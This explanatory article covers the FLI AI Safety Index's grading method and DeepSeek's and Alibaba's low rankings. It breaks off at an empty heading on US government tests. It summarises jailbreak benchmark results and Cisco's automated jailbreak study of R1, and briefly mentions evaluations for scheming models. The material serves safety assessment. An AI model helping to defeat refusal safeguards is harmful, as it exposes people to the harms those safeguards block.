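# DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom of the 2025 AI safety index rankings

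## What the AI Safety Index measures and how a grade is made

The AI Safety Index grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, gathers the evidence and publishes the results, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. Four editions have appeared so far, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came last of seven companies in July 2025. In December 2025, another Chinese developer, Alibaba Cloud, came last of eight, one place below DeepSeek.

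### The publisher

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 according to its *Our mission*, is a campaigning organisation with firm views about the companies in its index. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), it calls for a pause on frontier AI experiments (the training of ever more advanced models) and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human experts at general tasks). It also wants governments to license and audit AI developers and make them liable for harm. Over 30,000 people signed its March 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories to a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

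These views have shaped the index. One of its six subjects is how companies plan to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability, which FLI included partly because the leading governance codes do not explicitly address it. Since December 2025 the index has also considered whether a company endorsed FLI's own superintelligence statement. Another subject rewards companies for publishing policies roughly like "responsible scaling" policies, in which a developer promises to slow down once its models become dangerous, even though FLI has criticised such policies as voluntary restraint that comes too late. Any company that says little in public about extreme risks therefore starts at a disadvantage, whether or not it is Chinese.

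### The companies

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI. FLI picked companies it expected to build the most powerful models by 2025. Zhipu, which appears as Z.ai in later editions, was the only Chinese company, and FLI included it so that the index would represent leading developers globally. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024) that the index was meant to show the public where the companies stand on safety.

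DeepSeek is a Hangzhou developer founded in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) assessed its reasoning model R1 in both 2025 editions of the index. FLI added the company in July 2025, citing its efficient training methods and its growing influence in Chinese AI (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, July 2025). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen family of models through its Qwen team. FLI added it in December 2025, when it drew its list mainly from the ten best-performing models on LMArena, a public leaderboard (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, December 2025). FLI lists the model as Qwen3-Max and the company as "Alibaba Cloud". It most likely uses that name because the Qwen team belonged to Alibaba's cloud division, and it kept the label in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, July 2026). The grade therefore applies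 to Alibaba as the developer of Qwen and does not cover its shopping sites or the security of its data centres.

### The six domains

FLI sorts its evidence into six domains, each containing several indicators. An indicator is a single item, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. The first edition had 42 indicators, and the later ones had between 33 and 37.

Risk assessment covers what a company did to find out whether its current flagship model is dangerous. The main evidence is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or cause other severe harm. Companies usually publish the results in a system card (or model card), a document that accompanies a model and describes how they tested it. The amount of detail also matters. In the July 2025 evidence tables, FLI classed a bare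 statement that evaluations had taken place as "low detail" and reserved "high" for extensive explanations of individual tests and their methods.

The current harms domain covers how models behave today: their safety benchmark results, resistance to attack, watermarking of output and handling of users' data. A common form of attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A company that releases a model's weights, or parameters, lets anyone run or modify it. The July 2025 panel criticised this practice because malicious users can remove the safeguards by training the model further, but it acknowledged that people who run a model on their own machines get the highest level of privacy. Releasing weights can therefore count both for and against a company in this domain.

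The safety frameworks domain covers the documents in which companies state which severe risks they track, at what thresholds they will act, and what they will do when a model reaches one. All six companies in the first edition had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit and pledged to write such frameworks, including conditions for pausing development if they could not manage a risk. FLI takes the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

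Existential safety covers how a company is preparing for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including its strategy for keeping control of them, its monitoring of models used internally, and its safety research. Releasing model weights counts as supporting outside researchers in this category, although two reviewers in December 2025 doubted that the benefit outweighs the harm for the most advanced models.

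The governance and accountability domain covers whether a company's legal structure gives safety any priority over profit, and whether employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The information sharing domain covers how openly a company tells the public and governments about its models, their risks and any serious incidents.

### From evidence to a letter

Each edition begins with desk research. For the July 2025 edition, FLI collected evidence between 24 March and 24 June from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results, leaders' public statements and press investigations. It also sent each company a 34-question survey and allowed about three weeks for answers. Nearly half of the questions concerned whistleblowing, and most of the others covered external testing, internal use of new models, and safety teams. Companies publish little about any of these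 subjects. The survey is voluntary, but participation affects the grade in what is now the information-sharing domain. In 2024 FLI deducted one grade step in that domain from companies that did not take part, and in 2025 it counted participation as one of the domain's indicators.

FLI then compiles grading sheets, which are tables listing each indicator's definition, the reason for including it, and the evidence on each company with links to the sources. It prefers companies' own documents to secondary reporting. FLI publishes the sheets, so anyone can read the evidence it gave the reviewers. The reviewers may also have used other information, since the 2024 instructions allowed them to draw on anything else they knew or had access to, including their own expertise.

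The panel had seven members in 2024, six in July 2025 and eight in December 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported seven for July 2026. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. FLI selects them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but this does not make them neutral on the subject. For example, David Krueger of the University of Montreal works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

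Reviewers had fifteen days to grade in the summer of 2025 and ten in November. They grade only the domains that match their expertise, giving every company a letter from A-plus to F in each domain and adding a short justification if they wish. The grading sheets define each letter in absolute terms, so every company could pass or fail. On the 2024 scale for risk assessment, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the level of risk, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged in assessing risk.

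The index sets no fixed weights for indicators within a domain. In July 2025, one reviewer grading safety frameworks emphasised how companies treat and govern risks, reasoning that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. Another reviewer, given the same information, could care most about how well a company identifies risks. FLI concedes that leaving room for expert judgement makes the grades somewhat less consistent.

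FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades into grade points, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. In December 2025 it required at least three reviewers per domain. Anthropic's scores in that edition, in the order of the domains above, were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. Their average is 2.67, which matches the overall score FLI published. The same calculation reproduces the other seven companies' overall scores to within rounding, which confirms that the domains carry equal weight.

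Each domain counts equally toward the overall score, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. In December 2025, safety frameworks had four indicators and information sharing had ten. If a reviewer gave equal weight to every indicator in a domain, each one in safety frameworks would decide about 4.2 per cent of the overall score and each one in information sharing about 1.7 per cent. Safety frameworks and existential safety together make up a third of the overall score, and a company that has published neither a framework nor a plan for superhuman AI can do little to raise that third by improving its benchmark results. A rise of one full letter in a single domain, say from D to C, lifts the overall score by only 0.17.

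### Grade points and rounding

FLI uses the American grade-point scale. Its reports give the values for A+ through B+ and the zero for an F, and its web pages also give those for B, C and D. The remaining values in the table are the usual American ones. The right-hand column is inferred from FLI's published scores and letter grades.

| Letter | Grade points | Averages that receive this letter (inferred) |
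|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.3 | 4.30 |
| A | 4.0 | 4.00–4.29 |
| A- | 3.7 | 3.70–3.99 |
| B+ | 3.3 | 3.30–3.69 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.00–3.29 |
| B- | 2.7 | 2.70–2.99 |
| C+ | 2.3 | 2.30–2.69 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.00–2.29 |
| C- | 1.7 | 1.70–1.99 |
| D+ | 1.3 | 1.30–1.69 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.00–1.29 |
| D- | 0.7 | 0.70–0.99 |
| F | 0 | 0.00–0.69 |

FLI appears to round an average down to the next grade boundary rather than to the nearest one. Anthropic's 2.67 was published as a C-plus, although it is only 0.03 below the value of a B-minus and 0.37 above that of a C-plus. Meta's 0.65 in December 2024 was an F, although a D-minus, at 0.7, was much closer. Every overall and domain grade in the first three editions fits this rule except for one letter in a July 2025 summary table, where DeepSeek's 0.85 for current harms appears as a D. The detailed table in the same report lists it as a D-minus, which is consistent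 with the rule. The top grade of July 2026 also fits, since eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put Anthropic first with 2.66, and no company got more than a C-plus.

Under this rule, a small difference in scores can change the letter grade when the average is near a boundary. If four of five reviewers give a domain a D and the fifth gives it a D-minus, the average is 0.94 and the published grade is a D-minus, which only one reviewer chose. An F covers everything from 0 to 0.69, so companies with very different scores can receive the same letter. For companies that score close to 1.0, or well below it, the number is more informative than the letter.

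### What the reviewers' reasons leave unknown

FLI keeps individual grades confidential and does not reveal which reviewers graded which domain, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 1.0 means that reviewers generally agreed on a D or that their grades were an average of Cs and Fs. If a domain's score is exactly zero, however, every reviewer who graded it must have given an F, because no letter is worth less than zero.

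The panel members' reasons for their grades are also hard to recover. FLI summarises their comments and quotes some of them without names, often about the industry as a whole. Russell and another panel member, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, comment under their own names on the web page for the December edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but they discuss AI companies in general and don't explain any particular grade. The index also has no fixed weights, so a reader can find a plausible connection between a company's evidence and its average but can't show that one missing document lowered that average by a given number of points.

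The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies mainly on what companies choose to publish and cannot verify their claims independently. In July 2025, it acknowledged that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing may look the same to graders as one that runs no tests.

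## July 2025: DeepSeek enters the index with an F

DeepSeek entered the AI Safety Index on 17 July 2025 with an F and the lowest score of seven companies. FLI added it for its efficient training methods and its influence in China. FLI included only companies that had already released competitive models, so it left out developers such as Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build very advanced AI.

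### The scores

The table gives the domain scores behind each company's total, in grade points.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 2.64 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 2.10 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.80 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.76 (C-) |
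| xAI | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 1.23 (D) |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.06 (D) |
| Zhipu AI | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.62 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.37 (F) |

DeepSeek's six scores total 2.20, for an average of 0.367, which FLI published as 0.37. Four of the six are zeros, compared with two for Zhipu and one for xAI. DeepSeek got a D-minus for current harms, a D-plus for governance and accountability, and an F in the other four categories.

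Zhipu, the other Chinese company, finished 0.25 ahead of DeepSeek in overall score. The two scored the same in three domains, and two-thirds of the gap comes from information sharing, where Zhipu got a D. DeepSeek would have needed 4.20 points across the six domains for a D-minus overall, 2.00 more than it had. A D in any two of the domains where it scored zero would have been just enough.

The decimals in the scores give some indication of how many people graded each domain. DeepSeek's 1.35 for governance could be the average of a D and a C-minus from two reviewers, but no set of three or five letter grades averages exactly 1.35. All the scores for governance, risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks are possible with two reviewers, and those for existential safety are possible with three. Every score in information sharing is the exact value of a letter grade, which would happen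 if one person graded the domain or if several agreed on every company. FLI refers to "reviewers" in the plural for that domain, so agreement is possible. A zero in July 2025 may therefore reflect the opinion of only two people.

Current harms is the only domain based mainly on tests of the models, and DeepSeek's R1 did badly against jailbreaks in those tests. For the other five domains, the reviewers relied mostly on what the companies had published and on news reports about them.

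### No published tests for dangerous capabilities

FLI found nothing to credit to DeepSeek under any of the six risk assessment indicators. The company's 22-page technical report on R1 contains no safety evaluations. FLI entered "None" for DeepSeek in all four areas where it looked for dangerous-capability evaluations: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers). DeepSeek also reported no testing by outside experts before release, and it had no bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding ways to make a model misbehave.

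DeepSeek shared two of these gaps with most of its competitors. None of the seven companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations, and only Anthropic had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Groups of eight to ten participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards.

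The differences in published tests were much larger. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models had 122 pages, 36 of them on severe risks, while OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had about 31 pages, 16 of them on severe risks. Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave no results and almost no details, and got a D. Zhipu's technical report had a single page on safety evaluations, which may be why Zhipu scored 0.35. xAI had published no model card for Grok 3 and scored zero, as did DeepSeek. An F meant that a company offered no credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities, so a developer that had reported no tests could hardly have received any other grade.

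DeepSeek may nevertheless have been through tests that nobody published. According to FLI's notes to the reviewers, Chinese rules have since August 2023 required every generative AI service open to the public to pass a government-supervised security assessment and to file details of its algorithm. Regulators may run their own tests during this process. Companies prepare using a draft national standard that lists 29 security risks. A draft from February 2024 mentioned frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most advanced models might pose, but the version that FLI consulted did not. So a company could pass the Chinese assessment without ever testing its model for the dangers that the index covered.

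### No framework and no safety research

Giving DeepSeek a zero for safety frameworks took little judgement, because the company had not published a framework and the scale prescribed an F in that case. Zhipu also scored zero for having no framework, although it had promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024. FLI mentions no such promise by DeepSeek.

On existential safety, FLI searched DeepSeek's websites, technical papers and public statements for a strategy on managing advanced AI and found none. It also found no plan for monitoring or controlling models the company uses internally, and no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers. For published research on extreme risks, FLI used counts by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, and added its own figures for DeepSeek, Zhipu and xAI. Anthropic had 32 publications since 2023, Google DeepMind 28, OpenAI 12 and Meta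 6, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and xAI had none.

Only DeepSeek's open weights counted in its favour, as support for outside researchers, and they weren't enough to lift the average above zero. Meta, which had also released the weights of its leading model but had published some safety research as well, scored 0.33.

This zero hurt DeepSeek's rank less than the others did. Anthropic led the domain with only 1.00, a D, and matching that score would have added just 0.17 to DeepSeek's overall score. None of the seven companies had published a strategy with a numerical estimate of its chance of success. FLI also found no working safeguards at any of them against misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in internal use.

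### Information sharing

One of the domain's six indicators did not apply to DeepSeek, which FLI noted is not based in a G7 country. That indicator covered reports to the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices. DeepSeek also did not answer the company survey, but that alone can't explain an F, because Anthropic didn't answer it either and still scored 3.70, the highest mark in the domain.

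Two indicators covered how companies instruct their models. DeepSeek had published neither the system prompt for its hosted service (the instructions a model receives before a user types anything) nor a detailed specification of how its models should behave. FLI noted that people who run the open model themselves can write their own system prompt and modify the model. That control does not tell them how DeepSeek intended the model to behave.

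For serious incidents, FLI listed Chinese law in place of any voluntary commitment by DeepSeek. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that detects illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. A separate regulation on synthetic media requires providers to keep records and report incidents. These duties are stricter than a voluntary promise in that a company can't choose to drop them. But the reports go to the government, and the index gives most credit for public information.

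The last indicator was whether a company and its leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks. FLI found that DeepSeek and its leaders do not. It noted that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive, rarely speaks in public, and cited a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. If that report is right, the silence is at least partly due to a government restriction, and outsiders can infer little from it about the leaders' views on these risks.

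Zhipu's record suggests what a D required. Like DeepSeek, Zhipu had released its model's weights, kept its hosted service's system prompt private, published no behaviour specification and stayed outside the G7 process. But it answered FLI's survey. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, had each signed an international statement acknowledging catastrophic risks from AI. Zhipu had also helped found an industry group on security standards for AI agents, alongside Alibaba and other Chinese companies. These steps probably account for most of the difference between Zhipu's 1.00 and DeepSeek's zero. A Chinese company could take all of them, at least in principle, so DeepSeek's location doesn't fully explain its grade here.

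### Why governance earned a D-plus

DeepSeek got its best mark in the domain where FLI had the least evidence about it. FLI recorded it as an ordinary for-profit company, with no legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, and found no public whistleblowing policy. FLI rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, from protection of anonymous reporters to the independence of investigators, and gave zero wherever it had no information. DeepSeek averaged 0 out of 10. OpenAI averaged 3.56, the highest of any company, and FLI put the international standard for whistleblowing systems at 8.35. FLI found no cases of DeepSeek employees raising concerns, and no evidence of the company lobbying on AI safety laws.

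This seems to describe an F, which the scale defined as no meaningful accountability, but the reviewers' average was 1.35. FLI published no comment explaining the grade. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers marked companies down for bad conduct and had no evidence of any by DeepSeek.

The American companies' scores fit this reading. FLI says the reviewers gave significant weight to lobbying and lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety legislation, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Some reviewers also raised past retaliation against employees at Google and Meta. The evidence on Google included a lawsuit by an engineer who said the company had fired him for challenging one of its papers. The evidence on Meta included a US labour judge's ruling that severance agreements covering more than 7,000 laid-off workers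 were illegal. Google DeepMind scored 1.00 and Meta 0.85, both below DeepSeek, although each had made at least part of its whistleblowing policy public. Zhipu, for which the evidence was nearly the same as for DeepSeek, also scored 1.35.

DeepSeek had fewer opportunities to lose marks in this way. The lobbying indicator covered European and American legislation but no Chinese law. For Google and Meta, FLI searched for whistleblowing cases across the whole corporation, including parts with little connection to AI, and both companies have faced years of investigative reporting and congressional hearings. DeepSeek, a young private company in Hangzhou, has a much smaller public record. Its D-plus is therefore weak evidence that it treats its employees better than Google does.

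Governance supplied 1.35 of DeepSeek's 2.20 points, or about 61 per cent. If the reviewers had given it an F there too, its overall score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.37. Missing information counted heavily against DeepSeek in four domains but seems to have kept its governance grade from being lower, so better disclosure would not necessarily raise the overall score.

### What the reviewers criticised

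FLI's published comments contain little about DeepSeek itself. In the most pointed one, on current harms, the panel noted that DeepSeek's model failed particularly often when attacked. Most of the other criticism also applies to other companies. The panel criticised DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu for releasing model weights, and DeepSeek and Zhipu for having no safety framework. It said all four of the lowest-ranked companies lacked basic documentation of severe risks. FLI also noted that DeepSeek had published no technical research on extreme risks. FLI quotes individual reviewers on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not specifically on DeepSeek.

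The report's harshest criticism was of the whole industry and doesn't explain why DeepSeek came last. One reviewer called the state of existential safety "deeply disturbing" because no company had a workable plan for the superhuman systems it hoped to build. Another, who had given Anthropic the highest risk-assessment grade of all, had "very low confidence" that companies would detect dangerous capabilities in time. In a caution about the two failing companies, FLI acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and openness, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture.

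### Three recommendations

FLI gave each company examples of ways to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". It advised DeepSeek to:

- fix its extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks before its next release;
- do more risk assessment and publish the evaluations in future model cards;
- develop and publish a comprehensive safety framework.

Only the first recommendation was specific to DeepSeek. FLI gave xAI, Meta and Zhipu the same advice on risk assessment, and told Zhipu to publish its promised framework. It also asked all seven companies for a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling the superhuman AI they hope to build.

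The other companies' scores suggest how much following the last two recommendations would have raised DeepSeek's total. xAI's framework was a draft of about 2,000 words that SaferAI scored at 19 per cent, but the index reviewers gave it 1.50. A framework of that standard would have raised DeepSeek's total to 0.62, level with Zhipu. If DeepSeek had also matched Meta's 1.00 for risk assessment, its total would have been 0.78, a D-minus. DeepSeek could therefore have avoided the F without making R1 more resistant to attack, by publishing documents no better than some of its competitors' weakest. This assumes that the reviewers would have scored DeepSeek's documents as they scored xAI's and Meta's.

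FLI recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish whistleblowing policies, but it did not recommend this to DeepSeek. It also did not ask DeepSeek to answer the next survey. Either step would probably have cost less than a new programme of dangerous-capability tests.

### Other safety ratings in 2025

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also rated AI companies in 2025. SaferAI looks only at published safety frameworks, so it cannot assess a company without one. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described a scale with 65 criteria, where 0 per cent means a framework does not mention a practice and 100 per cent means the company carries it out in an exemplary way.

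The SaferAI scores that FLI gave its reviewers covered five companies: Anthropic (36 per cent), OpenAI (34), Meta (26), Google DeepMind (22) and xAI (19). DeepSeek had no score, and Alibaba was not yet in the index. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), SaferAI's July ratings covered twelve companies and found weak or very weak risk management at all of them. The newsletter does not list the twelve, so SaferAI may have rated DeepSeek, Alibaba or both.

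In July 2025, AI Lab Watch scored DeepSeek alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, but did not include Alibaba (Stein-Perlman, 2025). DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft got 0 per cent for sharing information about risks, a category in which Anthropic led with 35 per cent. DeepSeek, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got 0 per cent for planning how to handle dangerous capabilities if they arrive soon, and Google DeepMind had the highest score, 26 per cent.

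Stein-Perlman apparently also gave DeepSeek 0 per cent for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse and 0 per cent for protecting model weights from the most capable hackers. The second score barely distinguishes DeepSeek from the other companies, since none scored above 5 per cent. DeepSeek seems to have received 8 per cent in another category, where the highest score was 70 per cent.

These results agree with FLI's low grades, but they add less support than a fully independent assessment would, because FLI drew on AI Lab Watch for its count of safety research and on SaferAI for its evidence about frameworks. All three projects also depend heavily on what companies publish. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection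 of information. He had stopped maintaining the site by September 2025, three months before Alibaba entered FLI's index.

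## What safety tests showed about DeepSeek's R1

Of DeepSeek's July 2025 scores, only its 0.85 for current harms was based mainly on tests of its model. That score is a D-minus, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed it as a D in its summary table. Five of the domain's eight indicators were tests by outside researchers: three general benchmarks and two measures of resistance to attack. The other three covered watermarking, user privacy, and protection against fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model.

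R1 had results for four of the five tests. It did about as well as its competitors on most ordinary safety questions but did very badly when someone deliberately tried to get harmful answers out of it.

### Three benchmarks

HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford University, combines five tests and averages their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, and BBQ measures social discrimination. SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly dangerous requests. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones, and Anthropic Red Team measures how it handles hostile probing. BBQ has fixed correct answers, while two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge the responses to the other four tests.

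R1 averaged 0.87 across five tests, compared with 0.98 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.86 for xAI's Grok 3. About nine-tenths of the gap between R1 and o3 came from HarmBench, where R1 scored only 0.47 and o3 scored 0.98. On each of the other four tests, R1 scored at least 0.95 and was within 0.04 of the best model.

The second benchmark, AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse. Its risk categories come from government regulations and company policies, and its 5,694 prompts cover 314 specific risks. R1 scored 0.53, meaning it refused slightly more than half of the prompts. The best model, o3, scored 0.85, and Grok 3 was again just below R1, with 0.51. R1 was weakest on system and operational risks, such as cybersecurity. It scored 0.28 there, the lowest of the six models with results, while Grok 3 scored 0.37 and o3 0.80.

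TrustLLM is broader than the other two. Researchers from 45 institutions built it from over 30 datasets, and it measures truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. R1 scored 0.62 overall, in the middle of a range from 0.60 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 0.64 for Claude 4 Opus and Zhipu's GLM-4. With only 0.04 between the highest and lowest totals, the reviewers had little reason to grade any company above another based on TrustLLM. On truthfulness, R1 had the highest score of all seven models, 0.62, while o3 had the lowest, 0.43.

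| Company | HELM Safety | HarmBench part of HELM | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Current harms score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 2.50 |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| xAI | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| Zhipu AI | no result | no result | no result | 0.64 | 1.00 |
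| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The companies' grades follow HELM Safety and AIR-Bench fairly closely, except at the bottom. Grok 3 scored slightly lower than R1 on all three benchmarks, yet xAI finished 0.65 grade points ahead of DeepSeek. The reviewers must have had other reasons for putting DeepSeek last, most likely Cisco's jailbreak study and DeepSeek's release of R1's weights.

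### The Cisco study

Cisco, the US networking company, published its study of R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released the model. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had acquired, conducted it with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly chose 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, which also supplies part of HELM Safety. The sample covered six kinds of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. They then used an automated jailbreaking program to try every request on R1 and several other models.

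The researchers used each model's least random setting, which makes the results easier to reproduce. They used software to detect refusals, and people also checked whether the jailbreaks had worked. The attack success rate is the share of the 50 requests for which the program found a working jailbreak. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks out of 50 | Attack success rate |
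|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% |

Researchers tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, and their program supplied the jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had failed but incorrectly described the requests as 50 "common" jailbreak prompts.

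The sample of 50 requests shows that R1 had very little resistance to this attack, but it is too small to show that R1 was worse than Llama 3.1. The two models differed by only two requests, which could easily be chance. If R1 resisted 6 per cent of all 400 requests in HarmBench, a random sample of 50 would still include none of those about 4 per cent of the time. R1 and o1-preview differed by 37 requests, which is far too many to be chance.

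A bigger problem for the index is that the other models Cisco tested were older than the ones FLI assessed. By July 2025, FLI was assessing Anthropic on Claude 4 Opus, Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta on Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI on o3, and Cisco had tested none of these. DeepSeek was the only company whose Cisco result applied to the model under assessment. xAI and Zhipu had no Cisco result. FLI gave advice about jailbreaks only to DeepSeek, although Meta's older model had done almost as badly.

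The HarmBench part of HELM Safety is a fairer comparison in this respect because it covers newer models. R1 ranked second from last, just ahead of Grok 3. Its score of 0.47 and Cisco's 100 per cent measure different things. HELM's judges rated R1's answers to a standard set of prompts, while Cisco counted a failure whenever its program found a way past R1's safeguards, even if the model had withstood many earlier attempts.

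The same distinction matters for the domain's other attack test, a public contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The organisers divided successful attacks by the total number of conversations, so their rates were much lower, at 1.45 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.46 for o3, 4.14 for Grok 3 and 5.90 for Llama 4 Maverick. R1 was not included, and its 100 per cent cannot be compared directly with these rates because it was calculated differently.

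Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells a product, AI Defense, that tests models in a similar way, and its post on R1 recommended that businesses buy outside protection for their AI applications. That is a reason to replicate the test but not to dismiss its results, since Cisco published poor results for well-known American models too. One reader commented below the post that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better.

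Cisco's explanation for R1's weakness is much less convincing than its measurements. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised" the model's safety, but its study did not test this. The most resistant model it tested, o1-preview, was also a reasoning model, so reasoning by itself doesn't make a model easy to jailbreak. Another reader proposed the simpler explanation that DeepSeek put little effort into safety training.

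More recent work at Cisco gives another reason for caution. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that closed models ranked differently when attacks came in a single message than when they were spread over a conversation. They concluded that a single-message attack success rate alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on. By then, FLI had dropped the January 2025 result from its index, starting with the December edition.

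### Why open weights counted both ways

DeepSeek published R1's weights in full, and FLI found no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive further training. FLI's evidence for its reviewers included research in which further training efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2. Meta and Zhipu had released their leading models in the same way as R1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their leading models private and let customers fine-tune some models through services that kept the safety measures in place. Google had also released the weights of its less powerful Gemma models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

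Jailbreak resistance is a weaker measure of safety for a model with open weights, because anyone who can remove the model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. Several of Cisco's readers went further and argued that light restrictions are reasonable for an open model, because developers can add the filters their products need. That argument holds for developers who know the filters are necessary and add them, but it doesn't cover people who use R1 through DeepSeek's own app or through a product whose developer relied on the model's refusals.

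People could get more privacy by running R1 on their own machines, because DeepSeek trained by default on what they typed into its service. Every other company in the index except Anthropic did the same with its own service. Few individuals could run the full model, which has 671 billion parameters according to Cisco, but DeepSeek had also produced smaller versions with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion.

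The grades suggest that these reviewers thought the harm outweighed the benefit. xAI and DeepSeek had similar benchmark results, both trained on users' inputs, and FLI found no watermarking at either. The main differences were that xAI kept Grok 3's weights private, had a result in the Gray Swan contest, and did not appear in Cisco's study. Zhipu, which had released its weights and had no results in either attack test, scored 1.00, much closer to DeepSeek's 0.85 than to xAI's 1.50. Releasing its weights may therefore have lowered DeepSeek's grade more than the Cisco result did. The comparison is rough, because reviewers may also have marked Zhipu down for having so few test results.

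DeepSeek's 0.85 in this domain could be the average of a D and a D-minus from two reviewers, or of a C-minus and an F. On the domain's scale, a D meant that a model often caused problems and that serious harms were poorly controlled, while an F meant that serious harms were uncontrolled. Better behaviour from R1 could have raised DeepSeek's overall grade only slightly. Even with OpenAI's 3.00 in this domain, the highest of the seven, DeepSeek's overall score would have been just over the 0.70 needed for a D-minus.

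### The US government's tests

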